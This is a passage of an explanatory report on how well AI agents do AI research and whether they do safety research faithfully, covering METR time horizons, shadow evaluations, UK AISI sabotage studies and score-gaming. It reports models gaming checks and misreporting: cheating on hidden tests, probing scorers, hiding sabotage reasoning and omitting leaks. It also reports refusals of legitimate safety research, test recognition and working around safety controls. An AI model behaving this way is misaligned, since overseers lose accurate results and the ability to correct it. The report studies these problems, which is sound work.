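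The human times also come from people new to the project, such as a freelance contractor on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

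Despite these limits, the measure shows rapid progress. Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

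Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. METR detected more of it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with such runs:

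| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The model's propensity to cheat therefore prevented METR from measuring a capability.

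### Choosing the next step

A long task requires many decisions about what to do next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from January to March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

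Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic calls this an early signal that models are getting better at the judgement calls that research depends on.

But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher made a bad decision, and bad decisions are much easier to beat than typical ones. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, and it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of moments.

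The two figures allow a rough estimate of how often a researcher would have to take a detour before Claude became the better guide overall. If every decision is either a detour, where Claude wins 64% of the time, or a good choice, where it wins 20%, then about 68% of decisions would have to be detours for Claude to win half of them. Few working researchers are wrong that often. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, particularly if it could detect when a researcher was about to make a mistake, but Anthropic's test doesn't measure that.

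The test also stops after one step. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how well they would have worked. A model that makes one good suggestion may still fail to notice, days into a project, that the project isn't making progress.

### Whole research projects

*ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on longer stretches of research and still scores them automatically. It takes problems from recent papers that had found good solutions, and gives agents 12 to 24 hours to propose ideas and try them. An agent improved on the starting baseline in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, but one run beat the human solution. So the agent could occasionally do very good work, but not reliably.

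Other developers have had AI systems write complete papers and submitted them to conferences. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of AI agents write a machine-learning paper. Three failed before completion, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

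Having a paper accepted is weaker evidence of a system's research ability than it looks. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

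In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

They ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike any it has processed before. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors gave the agent's persona paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and its tabular data paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong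 Reject".

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and reviewed the literature without help, except that the evaluators had to fix one bug in the agent software. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

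The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it concluded that no good method existed and wrote a paper about that. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

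AI reviewers had told the agents about many of these weaknesses. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. They also stopped after spending less than half of their model budget. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents knew the rule.

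Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper again made no new contribution.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so the graders' preferences probably don't explain the rejections.

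Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the results, and the agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Some of the agents' helper programs misreported findings in five cases, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every one. An evaluator who relied on unchecked summaries could misjudge a model's capability, so evaluators would need to rerun at least some of the experiments.

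### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Solving a task fairly shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and budget it was given. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation, but they can't rule out that someone else would get better results from it.

The shadow evaluations had several elicitation problems. An earlier OpenAI model couldn't use the chosen agent software effectively, so Kirgis and colleagues switched to Opus 4.8. Without extended reasoning, Opus skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. Extended reasoning improved both the literature reviews and the writing. The software bug also forced the agent to restart from its notes 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The run with more restarts didn't fail in different ways, so the bug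 probably wasn't the main cause of the failures.

A simple prompt sometimes raises a model's score. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, its operators told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up. An evaluator who accepted the first submission would have recorded a lower score for the same model. Developers can also restrict a model's abilities. Anthropic limited Fable 5's performance on advanced AI research, so a poor result from the public version could reflect the restriction.

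Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the answers or similar ones. For example, if a model has already read about a training method, testing can't show whether it would have invented that method itself. Evaluators who want to test invention need a steady supply of new, unpublished discoveries.

Saturation causes a different kind of error, because once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, regards as effectively the maximum because benchmarks contain mistakes. For example, about 6% of the labels in one standard image-recognition test set are wrong or ambiguous, so a model could score 100% only by reproducing the errors.

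A fair score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do at that task, but not on its ability to do research in general, which may depend on skills the task didn't require. An evaluator can call a score fair only after checking for cheating and contamination, which takes time. METR normally needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, although the runs could in theory take about a day.

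### Good scores and rejected papers

Models from the same year made code run 52 times faster but wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of feedback they received. In the code-speed test, Claude could time each change and keep whatever helped. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project also had a score to improve. The agents in the shadow evaluations mostly got written criticism and had to work out which complaint was fatal and how to answer it.

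AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic judge of research could allow quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Feedback doesn't fully explain how well agents do. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun could time their training runs, but their best ideas still resembled published ones. Today's models seem strongest when they can reach the goal by tuning and combining known methods, and much weaker when they need a new idea or have to recognise that their current one is bad.

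People disagree about how much this weakness will slow AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If so, a model could fail every shadow evaluation and still speed up research a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

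Even on well-specified work, agents' success rates vary by type of task. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.

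Safety testers can learn from a model's good conduct while it rewrites training code, because a model that can make the code much faster could probably also slip a fault into it. For now, they can learn much less from its good conduct while it steers a research programme.

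## Does a research-capable system do safety research faithfully?

The best models now have enough engineering skill to damage a research project without being noticed, so testers can study whether they would. A model does safety research faithfully if it makes a real effort or openly declines, and gives a true account of what it did. Research sabotage means deliberately harming or slowing research while appearing to help. For example, a model asked to write training examples that teach a later model to accept being shut down could deliberately write ones that look fine but teach it nothing.

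To study whether models do safety research faithfully, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them research jobs in simulated AI companies. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* offers one reason a model might sabotage safety research: it may have learned to protect or expand its own capabilities and those of later models, even against its developers' intentions.

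### A research job in a simulated company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's first study, whose early results came out in November 2025. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, each as a research assistant in a set-up that imitated Claude Code running inside Anthropic.

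Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, simulated the rest of the company by writing the users' messages and making up the output of every tool the tested model called. Souly and colleagues built this on Petri, an open-source testing program from Anthropic. The original Petri often gave models suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs, so the team inspected the requests the real Claude Code sends and copied its tools.

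They built each scenario from four choices:

- The research goal was what the work should achieve. It might be to stop a model from reporting innocent users to the authorities, to weaken its drive to preserve itself, or to change its views on some issue.
- The activity was the method. The model might write training data, summarise experiments on different versions of a model, or choose a monitor to watch a model in public use.
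- The replacement threat depended on whose behaviour the research would change. In some scenarios the subject had the same name as the tested model, and in others it was a different, experimental model.
- Autonomy was how much the model worked alone. It either helped a user step by step or received the whole task at once, with a tool for reporting that it had finished.

Every scenario gave the tested model ways to do a worse job than it could. Doing so would usually make the subject model change less or end up closer to the tested model's own values.

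Souly and colleagues ran matched tasks with ordinary goals, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing its tool-calling errors, to isolate the effect of the research goal. If a model writes training data for mathematics but refuses to write training data that weakens self-preservation, the refusal is due to the goal rather than the task of writing training data.

The matching didn't work perfectly at first. The evaluator's instructions told it to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task", and it sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable to achieve this. For example, it turned a mathematics task into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Souly and colleagues therefore added versions without that instruction, which gave them five sets of scenarios:

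| Research goal | Subject of the research | Evaluator pushes for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The tested model | Yes |
| Safety | A different model | Yes |
| Ordinary | The tested model | Yes |
| Ordinary | The tested model | No |
| Ordinary | A different model | No |

### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, but people read a sample of these and judged every run in it to be a false alarm. In most, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. It is harder to know how many real cases the grader would have missed, and the researchers found the grader difficult to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to check it against.

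Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 did not show a similar pattern. On matched tasks, the goal of the research mattered most, since both models that often refused did so far more for safety goals than for ordinary ones. The overall refusal rate did not change when the research was about the tested model itself, which is surprising if one expects self-preservation to be the main motive.

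The choice of safety goals limits what the comparison between companies can show. Souly and colleagues chose the goals partly because early versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had reacted unusually to them. GPT-5 might have refused more often if they had chosen goals for their effect on it.

Refusals also limit the study's evidence about sabotage, because a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it. The models declined most often when they disliked the goal, so the study provides the least evidence about the tasks they had the most reason to sabotage.

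### Would a model continue sabotage that had already begun?

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, April 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in 297 scenarios. The scenarios varied the research goal, the method and the threat to the model's continued operation. This time the models always worked alone and ran inside the actual Claude Code program.

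Again, no model started sabotaging research unprompted. The two newest models almost never refused outright, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

Kirk and colleagues added a test in which the sabotage was already under way. They had a separate model produce realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research, including its reasoning and actions. They cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as the history of its current task. The tested model could correct the damage and tell someone about it, or continue the sabotage.

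Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning often didn't match what it told the user. UK AISI found this mismatch in 65% of the cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When there was a mismatch, the model typically thought about sabotage but presented its work as harmless.

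The institute repeated both tests in time for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which the company published in June. This round used more realistic simulations and the released versions of the older models. Again, no model sabotaged safety research unprompted. The other results were:

| Model | Partly refused safety research | Continued sabotage | Reasoning and output differed when it continued | Told real work from a simulated copy |
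|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 14.6% | 2% | 68% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 1% | 0% | 78% |
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 14% | 69% | 84% |

Mythos Preview's rate of continuing sabotage fell from 7% to 2% between the two rounds, while Opus 4.7's rose from zero to 1%. Both the simulations and the model versions had changed, so comparisons within one round are more reliable than comparisons between rounds. Within one round, Mythos 5 continued sabotage at least seven times as often as any other model. The mismatch figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are probably based on very few cases, because those models rarely continued sabotage.

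This may be less worrying than it seems for a company that uses Mythos 5, because the model didn't start the sabotage and might never be asked to continue such a task in real use. Language models also tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so some of this behaviour may be imitation. Kirk and colleagues report that the models in the April study were poor at recognising that someone else had produced the earlier steps.

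However, agents in an AI company do inherit unfinished work from other agents. If one agent began to sabotage a project, a second that took over its files might continue the sabotage instead of reporting it. In its remarks for the June system card, the institute adds that a small misaligned action might escalate into larger ones. It also thinks that models that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in some untested situation, but it doesn't know whether they are.

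For now, the 14% is best taken as a measure of how well a model recovers from a bad start, and the most capable of the four models did worst on it.

### Is refusing to help a safety failure?

Souly and colleagues read the transcripts and found three common reasons for refusals. The first was an objection to the research itself, for example on the grounds that self-preservation is sometimes valid or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. The second was that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without proper human approval. The third was that the task was too far-reaching, and in these cases the models offered advice but wouldn't change the training data themselves.

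Some of this behaviour seems acceptable. Many safety researchers would welcome a model saying that people should approve any work on its own training. It is more troubling if a model declines the work because it wants later models to keep a trait its developers are trying to remove, since it then puts its own view of what models should be like above theirs.

The institute's staff also encountered refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text because it described the test scenarios. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected that this would deceive models about their situation, and agreed only after the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

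An open refusal has a great advantage over sabotage because the researcher knows about it and can explain the purpose of the work, use another model or do the work by hand. Nobody relies on a bad result.

This advantage shrinks as people hand over more of the work. When working alone in the first study, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often used the tool for reporting a finished task when they hadn't attempted it. That tool was their only way to end the session, so they may not have been trying to deceive anyone. But a company that ran thousands of such sessions and counted only the completion reports would record the work as done. After two or three automatic reminders, a model sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started work.

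A pattern of refusals can also change the direction of research. If a model completed 95% of the tasks that make AI systems more capable but only 60% of those that make them easier to control, safety research would fall behind, even if every refusal were polite and well argued. A consistent tilt against safety work would therefore be a safety failure even if the model never deceived anybody, though a single open refusal is not.

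Anthropic treats refusals of legitimate safety research as a fault. Its own test consists of single requests for help with safety-related code, and Mythos 5 refused these less often than any earlier model the company had tested. The institute also considers the decline in refusals an improvement.

The decline could mean that newer models no longer object to the research, or that they still object but have learned not to refuse. The second would be worse than the original problem because the objection would now be hidden. The tests for unprompted sabotage are some evidence against it, since the newer models took on the disputed tasks and the testers didn't catch them sabotaging any. Partial refusals are harder to interpret. A model that does most of a task may object to the rest, may have run into difficulty or may have stopped early, and unless it explains why, the researcher has to guess.

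### Evaluation awareness

All of these results depend on the models behaving in the simulation as they would in a real company. Evaluation awareness could make this assumption false, because a model that recognises a test might behave better, either to pass or because a suspicious situation reminds it of its principles.

Souly and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the unprompted measure, an AI system searched each transcript for any mention of a test, and people checked what it flagged. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, where a mention would be most likely. Models often raised the possibility and then treated the scenario as real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model was convinced.

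In the prompted measure, the researchers either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or asked it at the end of a session whether the session had been a test. Their real examples were records of their own staff's work with Claude Code. They also summarised the tasks in those records and ran the same tasks through the simulation.

This last step separates two possible clues, the environment and the task. If a model can tell a real coding session from a simulated one on the same task, the clue is in the simulated environment. Souly and colleagues found that models mostly couldn't do this. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But models could tell the sabotage scenarios from the staff's everyday work, often because the tasks involved unusually sensitive and high-stakes research.

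By June, the institute's new methods for making simulations realistic had nearly stopped models from mentioning testing, and Mythos 5 never mentioned it in the unprompted sabotage test. But when the testers asked directly, Mythos 5 identified simulated copies of real work 84% of the time, better than any earlier model they had tried. The new methods had barely reduced this ability.

Neither measure establishes whether awareness changed the results. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It can also correctly identify a test when asked later, without having considered during the task whether it was being tested.

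A more direct approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found and weakened patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its good results.

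That experiment didn't use the institute's research scenarios, so its result can't be used to correct theirs. It does suggest that awareness of being tested explains some of a 2025 model's good results, but not all of them. The effect may be larger in models that recognise tests more easily. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, had voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

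### What zero cases can rule out

Even if the models had no idea that they were in a test, a clean result would leave room for rare sabotage. Let p be the chance that a model sabotages any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 runs,

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

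or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

In a million sessions, a company would see about 10,000 cases of sabotage at a rate of 1% and about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A model with the lower rate would still have a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 runs without an incident. Testers would need about three million clean runs to get the upper bound on the sabotage rate down to one in a million.

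Souly and colleagues report rates without a total number of runs, so their figures can't be used to calculate this kind of bound. The April study had 297 scenarios, and if each were one independent trial, the bound would again be about 1%. Running every scenario several times would lower the bound for those scenarios but would provide little evidence about scenarios outside the study.

Several things could make the real bound worse than 1%:

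| What might be true of 300 clean runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All are independent, and testers would catch any sabotage | 1% |
| Testers would catch only half of it | 2% |
| The model holds back whenever it recognises a test, which it does in four runs out of five | 5% |
| The runs are so alike that they are worth only 30 independent ones | 10% |
| The model holds back whenever it recognises a test, which it does every time | None |

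These cases are invented, but each reflects a real doubt about the studies. The institute's graders may miss things, the scenarios share a limited set of goals and methods, and the models can recognise the scenarios as tests when asked. The last row matters most, because extra runs of a recognisable test add no information if a model sabotages research only when it is sure nobody is testing it.

However, the institute chose goals that it expected models to dislike, while most requests in an AI company are for routine work such as fixing broken code. A model that sabotaged 1% of the test tasks might sabotage a much smaller share of ordinary ones. The bound applies to tasks like those in the test, so a company has to estimate how much of its work resembles them.

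### How realistic is a simulated company?

The institute partly answers the complaint that its assignments look suspicious by pointing out that real safety research at an AI company is also sensitive and high-stakes. A model that receives a real request to weaken self-preservation in a later model might also suspect a test. If so, the suspicion would affect its behaviour equally in both settings, and the test would still predict how it behaves in real research. The argument would fail if the model could tell real requests from simulated ones of the same kind, for example by learning to check whether its experiments use real computing power.

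A simulation also leaves out much of the job. The evaluator makes up experimental results, so no later model actually changes, and the tested model doesn't spend months with the same colleagues and files. The scenarios also don't cover every way of causing harm. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in a different set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, which a clean record on safety research would not have predicted. These attacks tamper with software that others depend on.

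An AI company can make its tests more realistic than an outsider can because it has real records and systems. For Mythos 5, Anthropic started 86 of its audit scenarios from internal sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety work. These scenarios were a small part of the audit, which included about 2,900 investigations. Across the whole audit, Mythos 5 rarely took concerning actions on its own initiative and scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

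Anthropic also tested whether Claude would disclose having seen leaked answers. Claude had to solve problems on Anthropic's real internal infrastructure, where access controls were deliberately leaky so that the answers were easy to come across. Claude models nearly always admitted to having seen leaked information when asked afterwards, but they were less likely to mention it in their reports when the instructions described using it as cheating. Even when told to report any leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen one. Failing to report a leak is much less serious than sabotage, but a researcher who read only the final report could overestimate what the model had achieved.

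The most realistic evidence comes from monitoring models at work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that internal monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious action or long-term strategic deception. Monitoring did find the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, apparently to finish the user's task. If a test run had the same chance of such an event, there would be at least a 97% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

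Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note similarly warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Monitoring real work avoids the problem of a fake company, but it can count only the sabotage that someone recognises. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) agrees that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, though it notes signs of covert underperformance in some. It also finds that even auditors with the whole record of the work still can't reliably detect deliberate sabotage.

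## Can people judge safety research done by AI?

A model that never sabotages anything can still produce bad safety research. It may misread an experiment, choose a misleading measure or miss a flaw that its human supervisors also miss. The reliability of its research is a safety property, because a company might release a dangerous model after relying on a mistaken result. People can observe this reliability only if they can tell good results from bad ones.

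How hard that is depends on the research. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Making a model refuse more harmful requests |
| "Normal science" | They check whether the data fit the explanation and whether its predictions hold | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
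| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it, because no experiment or proof can settle it in time | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe |

Most of the evidence on AI systems that do research comes from tasks with a score that can be checked. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), more than two-thirds of surveyed self-improvement systems check their results against a target that a machine can verify.

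### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's April 2026 supervision project had such a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Both were small open models from the Qwen family, and the strong one was about eight times as large as the weak one. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

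The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agents' method, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a strong model that reached 64.6% would have recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reached 79.4% would have recovered 0.97. One that ended up at 58% would score −0.1, because it would be worse than its teacher.

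The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at about $22 an hour. They did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded research direction. Without those directions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

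The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see their score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test part of the development process, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting those questions.

Many of the agents' methods were legitimate and easy enough to understand. One method kept only the half of the weak model's labels that best fitted the patterns in the strong model's representation of the examples. This recovered 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' methods took them far less time than devising such methods would have.

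The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a maths version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. In a coding version, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up. They did this only for the five questions they were least sure about.

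None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would game the score. They tried limiting the number of submissions, but this stopped the cheating only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. People could therefore police this project, but they had to check how the agents got their results as well as the results themselves.

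The score predicted less well whether a method would work elsewhere. The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths but only 0.47 on coding. Another recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

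This method had recovered 0.78 of the gap, according to the technical account, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that recovered 0.97 would perform at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring Sonnet 4's preferences was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

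### Improving the test result without improving the model

Human safety researchers have the same problem with scores. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%.

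They then rewrote the examples so that the AI system also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. But training on these test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations, so anyone who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

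A very different dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked better. Training on it reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in the audit. An AI researcher that saw only the original test would have had no reason to prefer the advice dataset, except that it needed less data.

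Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test can be worse than useless, since it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. They saw signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on artificial dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. The two models differed in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

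### Giving agents a broader target

Researchers can score agents on several tests if one is too narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) scored agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models.

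For each problem, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was a further benchmark. They also had to describe each method before seeing its results, so they couldn't change the explanation to fit them.

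On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the open-ended audits. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. These results support the lesson from Kutasov and colleagues' work and suggest that AI can do useful safety research when people have already found good ways to measure the problem.

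Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Luck can also mislead people when no agent cheats. For each problem, the reported method was the highest-scoring of about 150. If all 150 were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about two points, the highest score would typically be five points too high.

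This also affects the comparison with human researchers. On average, the agents took about six hours to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher got only one attempt and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results on the hidden benchmark and larger models are more informative because they show whether the agents' methods worked outside the contest.

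In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this same score, so the 65% could include gains that would not appear in a different audit.

### An automatic acceptance test

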